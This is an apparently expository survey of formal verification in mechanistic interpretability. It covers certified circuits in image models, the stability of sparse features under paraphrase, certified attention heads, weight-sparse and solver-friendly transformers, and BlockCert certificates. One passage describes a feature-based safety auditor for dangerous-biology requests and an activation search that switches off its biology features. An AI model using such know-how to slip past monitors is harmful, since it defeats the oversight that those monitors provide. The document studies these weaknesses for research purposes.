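Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer and limits how high or low each value can go. Suppose a neuron receives a number z between −1 and 3 and outputs ReLU(z), and somebody proposes z itself as a simpler stand-in. The gap between the two is ReLU(z) − z. It is 0 when z is positive and −z when z is negative, so it always lies between 0 and 1. A verifier can approach this answer in three ways:

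1. Intervals: ReLU(z) lies between 0 and 3, and −z lies between −3 and 1, so the gap lies between −3 and 4. This is valid but loose, because it allows ReLU(z) to be 3 while z is −1.
2. Lines: for z between −1 and 3, ReLU(z) lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. Subtracting z puts the gap between −0.25z and −0.25z + 0.75, and therefore between −0.75 and 1.
3. Splitting: if z is at most 0, the gap is −z, which lies between 0 and 1. If z is at least 0, the gap is 0. Together the two cases give the exact answer.

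The lines prove that the gap never exceeds 2. The claim that it never exceeds 0.5 has a counterexample at z = −1. The claim that the gap never falls below −0.5 is true, but the lines guarantee only −0.75, so a verifier that doesn't split gives no answer. Each split can double the number of cases, and no known method is fast on every network, so verifiers run under a time limit.

### A circuit and its network side by side

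*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Itamar Hadad, Guy Katz and Shahaf Bassan, uses a verifier to test circuits in image models. If M(z) and C(z) are the logits that the network and the circuit give the correct class of image z, the claim is

| C(z) − M(z) | ≤ δ for every z within ε of x

Here x is a real image, and "within ε" means that no pixel value changes by more than ε. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues copy the network, set everything outside the circuit to zero in the copy, and join the original and the copy into one larger network with a shared input. The verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs.

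A second query covers the choice of replacement values. The circuit runs on the original image x, while the full network runs on a varying image z and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's for every z in the region. This is like resampling ablation over every possible replacement, except that the replacements come only from images close to the original. If the region is small enough, the replacements hardly differ from the original activations, so even an empty circuit passes.

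To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. The certified version removes a component only if the verifier proves that the smaller circuit stays within the tolerance. The ordinary version checks the tolerance on three images. The table shows averages for the first query. "Robust" means that the verifier could later prove the property for the whole region.

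| Network | Components | Ordinary circuit: size, share robust, time | Certified circuit: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 72 filters | 16.5, 46.5%, 0.2 s | 19.2, 50 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9, 27.6%, 0.1 s | 29.6, 17 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6, 19.2%, 0.3 s | 15.8, 10 min |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8, 9.5%, 0.01 s | 6.8, 3 min |

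(The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits are robust by construction, and most are only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. But the comparison is unfair to the ordinary method, which never tried altered images. Searching the region for failures before removing each component would probably have found more robust circuits in much less time than the verifier took. The robustness rates also leave out the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier exceeded its limit of 45 seconds per query.

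For the second query, Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary ones found by zero or mean ablation. Between 33% and 63% of the ordinary circuits were robust, depending on the network and the ablation. Certification took up to 90 minutes per circuit. The certified circuits were not always larger than the ordinary ones. On the digit network, they averaged 17 neurons, while the ordinary ones averaged 19 or 20.

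Covering a larger region requires a larger circuit, which is less useful as an explanation. When the radius for the digit network rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 16 neurons to 29, which is most of the network. In the runway network, a radius of 0.01 already required nearly all eight filters.

The property being verified matters as much as the region. A tolerance of 2 on the correct class's logit doesn't constrain the other nine digits' logits, so the circuit and the network may still predict different digits. The circuit needed 28 neurons to stay within 4 of the network on every logit, but only 12 to guarantee that the correct digit kept at least half its original lead over the runner-up.

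All four networks are tiny compared with a language model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports a solver-checked circuit at GPT-2 scale, but only after altering the model.

### Four grades of minimality

With a fixed test of faithfulness, a producer can also make precise claims about a circuit's size. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components:

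v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR. The network's output is the XOR of all six values, and since equal values cancel, the output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful if it also gives x₂ on every input.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
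| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ |

The locally minimal circuit contains two useless components, v₂ and v₃, but removing only one of them spoils the cancellation. (The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit is v₁ to v₅. Removing any one of those five also breaks the circuit, so that example is in fact locally minimal.)

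Stronger guarantees of minimality take more queries. The method that needs the fewest queries puts the components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. For the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network, this takes about seven queries and guarantees only quasi-minimality. Trying to remove each filter once takes 72 queries. Repeating such passes until no remaining filter can be removed guarantees local minimality and may take 2,628 queries.

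A single pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition, because v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds for a test that combines both of their queries, provided that the replacement values come from a region at least as large as the input region. They also assume that any mixture of activations from different inputs could come from a single input. This strong assumption fails whenever two neurons copy the same value, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a single pass finds subset-minimal circuits in trained networks.

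Finding the smallest circuit by testing every subset of components is infeasible for all but the smallest networks. Hadad and colleagues instead look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. Suppose a network needs component a and at least one of b and c. Then {a} and {b, c} are blocking sets. The smallest sets that include a component from each are {a, b} and {a, c}, which are also the smallest faithful circuits. The paper proves that this match always holds when adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful.

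In practice, one can search for small blocking sets and then find the smallest set that contains at least one member of each. Its size is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues did this for 50 images of digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from the single-pass method matched the bound, so no smaller faithful circuit exists in those cases if the theorem's condition holds.

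Blocking sets would also make good certificates. For each set, the producer can supply inputs on which the network fails the test without that set's components, and the checker only has to run the network on those inputs. If two blocking sets have no component in common, the circuit needs at least two components.

### Sparse features under paraphrase

A sparse autoencoder can serve as a surrogate for a language model's activations. A transcoder does the same for an MLP layer, using sparse features to predict the layer's output from its input. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these surrogates still match the model and show the same features when the activations change slightly.

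The motivating case is an auditor who blocks a request when features related to dangerous biology are active. When Gemma 2 2B was given the sentence "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", four of the eight strongest features on the word "culture" concerned biology. A search of nearby activations found a point where all four were no longer in the top eight. That point might not correspond to any sentence, although the paper presents the change as the effect of replacing a word with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody".

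The same caution applies to Ladner and Althoff's main results. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of several paraphrases and took the lowest and highest values in each coordinate. These limits define a box, which an attack searched for the point that changed the top 20 features most. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, so a box around two sentences can have 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, of which only two are activations of real sentences.

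The table gives the lowest overlap the attack found, as a Jaccard index averaged over layers.

| Model and surrogate | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
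| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed the same, and 0.13 means about five. Real paraphrases may preserve many more.

Features, like circuits, can be perfectly stable without being faithful to the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the gap between the surrogate and the part of the model it stands in for. For a transcoder, the claim is that no coordinate of the output differs by more than δ:

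‖ MLP(h) − transcoder(h) ‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the box

The verifier proves an upper limit on the largest gap in the box, and an attack provides a lower limit. GPT-2's autoencoder has 24,576 features, but they are all in a single layer, so the verifier can bound each feature's ReLU with lines, as in the one-neuron example, and multiply the rest into one 768-by-768 matrix. The median time was 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop.

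In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified gap for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as much as the residual stream can change within such a box. The gaps grew in later layers and were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a nonlinear computation. The lower bounds from the attack grew too, so loose upper bounds don't fully explain the trend. Loose bounds are a bigger problem for some other surrogates. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and with full rephrasing the verifier couldn't determine whether 131,037 of them would be on or off. In Llama's layer 1, the attack found a median gap of 0.19, while the verifier could guarantee only an upper bound of 1.9.

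These results hold one layer at a time. A paraphrase that Ladner and Althoff didn't sample may produce activations outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. To cover the whole model, they would have to prove that every output from one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. They report that their boxes are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in layer 6 of GPT-2.

### Training a surrogate to be verifiable

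Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This lowered the certified gap by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell from 74 to 14, which makes the autoencoder's output easier to read.

Retraining improved the median limit substantially, but it was still about 50, which leaves a large gap. In a separate test with a box of radius 0.01 around each activation, the median was 30 for the retrained autoencoder and 11 for the original. So the retrained version is probably less accurate on the original sentences and does better only when the region is large.

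Retraining also did little to stabilise the features. The verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 throughout the box for only two or three of the original 20. It gives this guarantee if fewer than 20 other features could match the feature's lowest value anywhere in the box. Those other features may never all reach that value at the same point, so the true number that always remain could be higher.

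Some features may change because GPT-2's own computation changes, and an autoencoder whose features stayed fixed in those cases would be misleading. GPT-2 predicts a different next token on 21% of the paraphrases that replace a single word, and Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number of guaranteed features to this instability. But the 21% is a rate for real sentences, while the feature guarantee covers the whole box, so the two figures don't show how much of the features' instability comes from the model.

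### Two heads with the same label

Attention patterns don't need a surrogate, because the model computes them directly. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies three properties of an attention head over a region: which token it attends to most, how much attention it gives to chosen tokens, and how widely it spreads its attention.

The last two calculations use the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds give token A 50% to 70% of a head's attention, token B 20% to 50%, and token C 10% to 30%. Since A gets at least 50% and C at least 10%, B can get at most 40%, so A always gets more than B. The separate ranges for A and B would not rule out a tie at 50%. If we only need to certify which token gets the most attention, bounds on the differences between the raw attention scores are enough.

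Wang and colleagues had labeled heads 0.1 and 0.10 of GPT-2 small as Duplicate Token Heads because they attend from the second "John" back to the first. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences of this kind. They let all coordinates of every token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, shift simultaneously, each by up to ε. The table shows how often they could prove that the most-attended token stays the same, with head 0.6 for comparison.

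| Head | Expected attention on the unaltered sentence | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 31 of 60 | 47% | 7% | 0% |

The two heads already differ on the unaltered sentences, so the paper overstates its point when it describes the difference between 100% and 1.7% as invisible from single inputs. Still, the counts on those sentences wouldn't have predicted the result, since head 0.6 had a slightly lower count than head 0.1 but a far higher certification rate.

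A missing certificate doesn't prove that a head is unstable, because the bounds may be too loose. In a broader test of GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001, Zhang and colleagues certified 70.2% of cases, and attacks changed the most-attended token in 27.3%. That leaves 2.5% undecided, so most of head 0.1's failed certifications probably reflect real instability.

A head with stable attention is not necessarily important. Zhang and colleagues trained a toy transformer with two heads to find a marked token. The head with more stable attention contributed less, because the task requires attention that moves with the input. Over 20 training runs, removing the more stable head left accuracy under attack at 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the common pruning rule of removing the head with the smaller gradient.

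### What fits inside a small ball

A small change to every pixel of an image gives another image, such as the same scene with a little camera noise. Text has no equivalent, because a user can only choose tokens. In BERT-tiny, another model that Zhang and colleagues tested, the median distance from a token embedding to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. Even the two closest of the 30,522 embeddings differ by 0.030 in at least one coordinate, which is 30 times the radius of 0.001, so the only text inside the region is the original sentence. GPT-2's embeddings may be spaced differently, but its two heads separated at half that radius.

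Such a certificate could still matter if an attacker can alter embeddings directly, and Zhang and colleagues note that this kind of region is standard in transformer verification. But a regulator who learns that a head is stable within 0.0005 learns nothing about how it behaves when the sentence is reworded.

Zhang and colleagues also built regions that do contain real text, by combining the embeddings of five paraphrases of the same length. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ball. In BERT-tiny's first layer, both heads passed every test within the ball. Over the paraphrase regions, one head kept its most-attended token in 43% to 57% of cases and the other in 0% to 57%, depending on the set of paraphrases. Like the boxes around activations, these regions contain many points that aren't sentences.

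### Sampling inside a guarantee

The result for the two GPT-2 heads comes from a formula for the first layer. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues approximate everything before the layer with a linear function and add an allowance for the error. A proof needs the largest error anywhere in the region. They estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2, but the samples can miss the worst case.

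This has already happened in a similar step, where Zhang and colleagues check GPT-2's final prediction using 20 samples. With a factor of 1.5, attacks overturned two certified predictions. The researchers then raised the factor to 2, and attacks overturned no certificates in 450 tests. Those tests included the ones used to choose the factor, so they are weak evidence that 2 is large enough.

The paper argues that the guarantee remains sound because a formula gives an upper limit on the error that is always larger than the sampled estimate. That argument fails because the sampled estimate can still be smaller than the true error. Using the formula's limit instead would make the guarantee valid but very weak. In the toy model where the paper compares the two, the limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

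Some of the published rates are also impossible for a sound method. If an attack breaks a property in 11% of cases, no sound method can certify it in more than 89%. For the share of attention on chosen tokens in GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues report certifying 95.4% of cases, although their attack left only 89.0% unbroken. At a larger radius, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. They present this as an advantage of their method, but either the certification and attack rates measure different things or some certificates are wrong. The certification rate for the most-attended token in the last layer of a four-layer toy model was also too high, at 85% when the attack left 80% unbroken.

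The first-layer results for GPT-2's most-attended token don't have this problem, because the certified rate stays below the attack's limit at every radius tested. A checker should treat a certificate that depends on sampled errors as a measurement, and a single counterexample is enough to refute it.

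## Changing the network so that its explanation can be checked

Trained transformers are hard to verify partly because nobody designed them to be verified. Some researchers therefore change the network to make claims about it easier to check. OpenAI trained language models with very few connections so that a person can read a whole circuit. Neel Somani, an independent researcher, replaced the components that a solver handles badly, then proved four properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small.

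### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and lowered the share they kept over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a network reads from and writes to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

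They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code.

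The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a single weight. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. The first is active for either kind of mark, while the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the matching closing mark.

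Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the explanation than the size of the circuit.

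At a fixed size, sparser models have simpler circuits but predict code less well. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the extra computation as a problem, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

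### Why OpenAI settled for mean ablation

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the standard of causal scrubbing, which would let them swap any two activations with the same claimed meaning. When they allowed each node only two values, one for "on" and one for "off", only some circuits still worked. In early experiments, resampling just the irrelevant activations was already a much harder test than mean ablation.

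They therefore used mean ablation, with averages taken over the training data. They argue that unnatural activations should hurt performance far more often than they help, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also found that removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. Even so, they expect full confidence to require some form of causal scrubbing.

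The defence leaves out the pruning program, which searches for ablations that keep the loss low and so may find the unusual ones that help. Drori (2026) tested this with a nonsense task in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran," the circuit had to continue with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason for the model to have learned this rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

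Drori also pruned a model 100 times on sentences with two people of opposite genders, where the right pronoun refers to the first person. A circuit can solve this task by using the first name, or by using the second and predicting the opposite pronoun. On sentences with two people of the same gender, only the first method works. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong.

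These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, though Drori suspects that mean ablation would have been more faithful. Their results are evidence against the pruning method rather than sparse training, and Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But a checker can't treat a small, low-loss circuit as an explanation of the model until the circuit passes a test that the pruning program didn't optimise for.

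Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by explaining one weight at a time. A language model writes a short Python function that selects the positions in a text where the weight matters. Keeping the weight at only those positions, and setting it to zero elsewhere, must restore at least 75% of the performance lost by zeroing it everywhere. Keeping it at only the other positions must restore at most 25%. The function may select no more than half of all positions, since otherwise a function that selected every position would pass.

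On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed, and so did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. In a dense model with the same design as the story model, only 1.5% passed. A checker can rerun this test without trusting the language model that wrote the function. A pass shows when a weight matters but not what it contributes, and most weights in the sparse models still have no explanation that passes.

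### Components that a solver can handle

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first released in May 2026 and revised in July, Somani uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which tries to find values that satisfy a list of conditions or prove that none exist. To prove a claim about a circuit, the checker gives the solver the circuit's arithmetic and the negation of the claim. The claim is true if no values satisfy both, and any values that do are a counterexample.

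Solvers work best with addition, multiplication by fixed numbers, and choices between a few cases. Somani therefore made four replacements:

- Sparsemax replaces softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares of attention. Softmax uses exponentials. Sparsemax subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the results add up to 1. Scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5 become 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while softmax gives about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Once the solver knows which shares are zero, the rest is linear. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, had already used sparsemax to verify transformers exactly.
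- LeakyReLU replaces GELU, the smooth curve in GPT-2's MLP layers. It consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so each neuron gives the solver two simple cases.
- The July version has no normalization. GPT-2 repeatedly divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, which involves division and square roots. The May version used a substitute built from simpler steps, but this created many cases. In one small model, half the inputs lay so close to a border between cases that the verifier couldn't certify them.
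- Short programs replace some attention heads. Even with sparsemax, a head multiplies queries by keys and attention by values, and products of two unknowns are hard for a solver. A program instead chooses where to attend by a fixed rule about tokens and positions, and what the head copies from there is then a linear calculation.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, showed how to remove normalization from a trained model. They replaced the varying standard deviation with a fixed average, one place at a time, and trained the model briefly after each change. Removing normalization also makes ordinary explanations more accurate. In GPT-2 small, a common estimate of each head's direct effect on the logits was off by 49% on average before normalization was removed, and exact afterward.

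In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used programs to approximate attention heads in ordinary language models. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. But in one of the models, TinyLlama, deleting the same heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did, until about a quarter were gone. A small rise in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that a program describes what the head it replaces does.

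### Four properties

Let C be the circuit, D the declared domain, and P a short reference program that gives the right answer, such as "repeat the kind of quotation mark that opened the string". The circuit's decision, d(C, x), is the allowed answer with the highest logit on input x.

| Property | Formal claim | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | d(C, x) = P(x) for every x in D | The circuit always agrees with the program |
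| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, some x in D has d(C, x) ≠ d(C without e, x) | Setting any one edge to zero changes at least one answer |
| Invariance | d(C, x) = d(C, x′) for all x and x′ in D that differ only in irrelevant ways | Changing the words inside the quotation marks, for instance, doesn't matter |
| Robustness | G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)) for every x in D and every η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε | Small shifts in the final activations never change the answer |

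In the last row, r(x) is the circuit's residual stream after the last layer, and G turns it into a decision. The condition on η means that no coordinate shifts by more than ε.

Invariance follows from equivalence if the program ignores the irrelevant words, because the circuit must then ignore them too. Edge necessity is what Hadad and colleagues call local minimality, so the circuit may still contain a group of edges that could be removed together. None of the four properties compares the circuit with the full network; Somani treats that comparison as a separate claim.

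A solver can find errors that a test set misses. In the May version, Somani fitted a small surrogate to the behaviour of a sparse quotation-mark circuit and searched for a program that matched it. One program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver then found a three-token input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks, for which the program output "double" and the circuit output "single".

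### How far the final activations can shift

Without normalization, each logit is a weighted sum of the final residual stream's coordinates. Let u_y be the weights for the circuit's answer y and u_t those for a rival t. If every coordinate can shift by up to ε, the gap between the two logits can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. The answer therefore stays the same for any shift smaller than

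ρ(x) = (logit of y − logit of t) / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

With several rivals, the smallest such value counts.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), and the weights are (2, −1, 0) for "double" and (−1, 1, 1) for "single". The logits are 1.0 and −0.5, a margin of 1.5. The weights differ by (3, −2, −1), whose absolute values add up to 6, so the radius is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. Shifting the coordinates by −0.25, +0.25 and +0.25 produces a tie, but "double" keeps the higher logit if every coordinate moves by less than 0.25.

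### Three edges and 1,280 prompts

In the GPT-2-sized model, the final quotation-mark circuit has three edges, and all four properties hold on a declared domain of 1,280 prompts. The proof took 66.61 seconds, including about 16 seconds to simplify the circuit's arithmetic once and then about 0.04 seconds for each prompt.

The proof is fast because it no longer needs a search. On each prompt, the program fixes where the head attends, and the verifier calculates every LeakyReLU's input as an exact fraction. The sign of that fraction determines which of the LeakyReLU's two lines applies. For the first three properties, the proof amounts to running the circuit on every prompt without rounding errors. Only robustness covers infinitely many cases, and the formula above determines whether it holds.

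The smallest radius was 0.01515. The model's residual stream has a standard deviation of about 0.30 near the output, so the guarantee covers shifts of about 5% of that in every coordinate. These shifts occur after the circuit has run, but rewording a prompt changes the activations from the first layer on, so the radius doesn't show how the circuit handles new wording.

Somani set rules in advance for a test on held-out prompts, and the quotation-mark circuit got one of the prompts wrong. Somani then added the held-out prompts to the declared domain and built the final version using all 1,280 prompts, so the paper makes no claim about any other prompt.

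On a second task, choosing the right closing bracket, an exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads. Somani reports this and doesn't count the circuit as a sparse explanation. So even a network made of solver-friendly components may spread a simple behaviour over all its heads.

### Training around an installed program

Replacing a head with a program disturbs the network. When small models were retrained with the program in place to repair this, they learned another way of doing the task, and the program no longer affected the answer. Somani then added training pressure based on ablating heads one at a time, but the computation moved to a new head. Ablating the program heads both separately and together during training worked better, though extracting the circuit again could still reveal a new path and require another round.

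A bypass is dangerous for a checker because the proof can remain valid. The circuit containing the program still has all four properties, but the network computes its answers outside that circuit.

For the GPT-2-sized model, Somani therefore froze every weight outside the program heads. Training could adjust only what those heads copy and how they write it to the residual stream. If L is the operation that sets the program heads' output to zero, then

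L(network after training) = L(network before training)

Applying L before and after training gives the same network, because training changed only the parts that L removes. Any route around the program that works after training must therefore have worked before it. A checker can compare the published digital fingerprints of the other weights to confirm that they didn't change.

This argument doesn't rule out a bypass that already existed, and an audit found one, a backup route that gave the right answer on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The proof shows that the three-edge circuit can do the task on its own, but the full model hardly needs it.

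### A different model from the one in use

Somani says that the result doesn't verify unmodified GPT-2. A regulator learns little about a company's released model from a proof about a different one.

One reply is that engineers design transformers, so they can require them to be easy to check, as programmers do with certifying algorithms. This answers the objection only if people would use the altered model, which depends on how much they would have to give up.

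| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Remove normalization from GPT-2 small | Loss rises by 0.067 |
| Remove normalization from GPT-2 XL, about 12 times larger | Loss rises by 0.025 |
| Use sparsemax in a GPT-2-sized model | Loss rises by 0.063 |
| Use Somani's substitute for normalization | Loss rises by 0.184 |
| Set most weights to zero | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

A company might accept the changes that reduce performance least, but even these can cause rare, severe failures. On one large text collection, removing normalization raised GPT-2 XL's average loss from 2.4 to 130. Baroni and colleagues traced the increase to a very small number of sequences, and the median loss hardly changed.

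The less demanding changes make a circuit easier to encode but not necessarily small, as the bracket task shows. Weight sparsity does make circuits smaller, but it is too demanding to use on leading models. Somani suggests training a model to move a scattered behaviour into a program, but nobody has yet shown this to work at that scale. For now, checkability is a realistic design requirement for individual components but not for a whole language model.

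Altered models can still help explain ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The bridges are only approximate, so a proof about the sparse model wouldn't apply to the dense one. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes having to train a special model as a downside, but one accepted because it makes the circuits so clean.

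Researchers can also use an altered model to test the tools they use on ordinary ones. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer be active at a time. Each layer's output is then a sum of eight known vectors. These vectors provide a reference answer, which ordinary models lack, for testing methods that claim to break activations into features. The vectors found by a transcoder had an average similarity of 0.71 to the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for those found by a sparse autoencoder.

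## What the checker receives and what it has to trust

Whichever method the producer uses, the checker receives a package of files and instructions. For an ablation claim, such as the one about the name-copying circuit, the package needs at least seven items, and the producer shouldn't control all of them.

| Item | Who should choose it | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | The checker, by naming the model that people will use | The claim is about another version |
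| Claim | The producer proposes it, and the checker decides whether it matters | The claim is true but answers nobody's question |
| Declared domain | Both agree on it, and the checker draws the inputs | The producer picks inputs that give a good score |
| Ablation rule and comparison group | Both, before the test | The producer reports whichever rule looks best |
| Code | The producer for the explanation, the checker for the test | The checker repeats a bug or a trick |
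| Expected values | The producer predicts them, and the checker sets the pass mark | The pass mark moves after the results are in |
| Hashes | The producer publishes them, and the checker recomputes them | Files change unnoticed |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. With a standard function such as SHA-256, changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known way to make two files with the same hash. If the producer publishes the hashes before the checker draws the inputs, the producer can't adapt the explanation to those inputs.

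The expected values should include exact numbers for the producer's own inputs, so the checker can confirm that the setup works. For inputs the checker draws later, the producer can only predict a range, and comparing the results with that range is the real test of the claim.

### BlockCert as a worked case

BlockCert, which Andric modelled on proof-carrying code, produces a package for one transformer block at a time, usually an attention layer and the MLP layer after it. The package contains a surrogate for the block and a certificate with these fields:

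- Context: the model's name, the block's number, a description of the prompts, the error thresholds and the pass marks.
- Measurements: the largest and average error, and three coverage figures.
- Hashes of the files that hold the surrogate's weights, probes, masks and biases.
- A verdict, certified or not.

The error on a token is the distance between the surrogate's output and the original block's. The coverage figures are:

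- Activation coverage: the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01.
- Path coverage: the share of tokens on which all yes-or-no decisions match, such as which positions the attention mask blocks.
- Loss coverage: the share of the model's total loss that comes from tokens whose loss changes by at most 0.001 when the surrogate replaces the block. If three tokens have losses of 4, 1 and 1, and only the first changes by more than that, loss coverage is 2/6, or 33%.

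A block usually passes with 94% activation coverage and 90% loss coverage. The verification tool then makes three checks:

1. The hashes of the files match those in the certificate.
2. Recomputing the measurements gives the recorded values, within a small tolerance.
3. The verdict follows from the measurements and the pass marks.

The tool works from the released files. If those files include the producer's recordings of the original model's activations, a dishonest producer could fake them. The checker should therefore run the original model and record the activations again.

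| Model | Blocks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Early blocks, on two prompts | Average error of about 0.0000002, coverage of almost 100% |
| TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | All 22 | Activation coverage from 94.5% to 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0, 5 and 10 | All three certified, with errors of around 0.01 |

Andric also built a TinyLlama entirely from surrogates. Its perplexity on a set of test prompts was 253.1618, within 0.00006 of the original's.

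The match is so close because, in all these experiments, each surrogate has the same design and weights as the original block. Andric attributes the remaining errors to numerical differences between two programs that do the same calculation. A valid certificate therefore shows only that a copy of the block behaves like the block, and Andric acknowledges that the format doesn't make the block's computation understandable. The format would be more useful with a simpler surrogate, such as a short program in place of an attention head, because the errors would then measure what the explanation misses.

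The figures also hold only for the recorded prompts. TinyLlama's standard set has four prompts with 90 tokens in total, and a harder set has ten prompts with 251. Coverage hardly differed between the two sets in the five blocks that Andric compared, but a copy should do about as well on any prompt. (The paper gives block 15's coverage on the harder set as 94.5% in one place and 95.5% in another. Replaying the certificate would settle which is right.)

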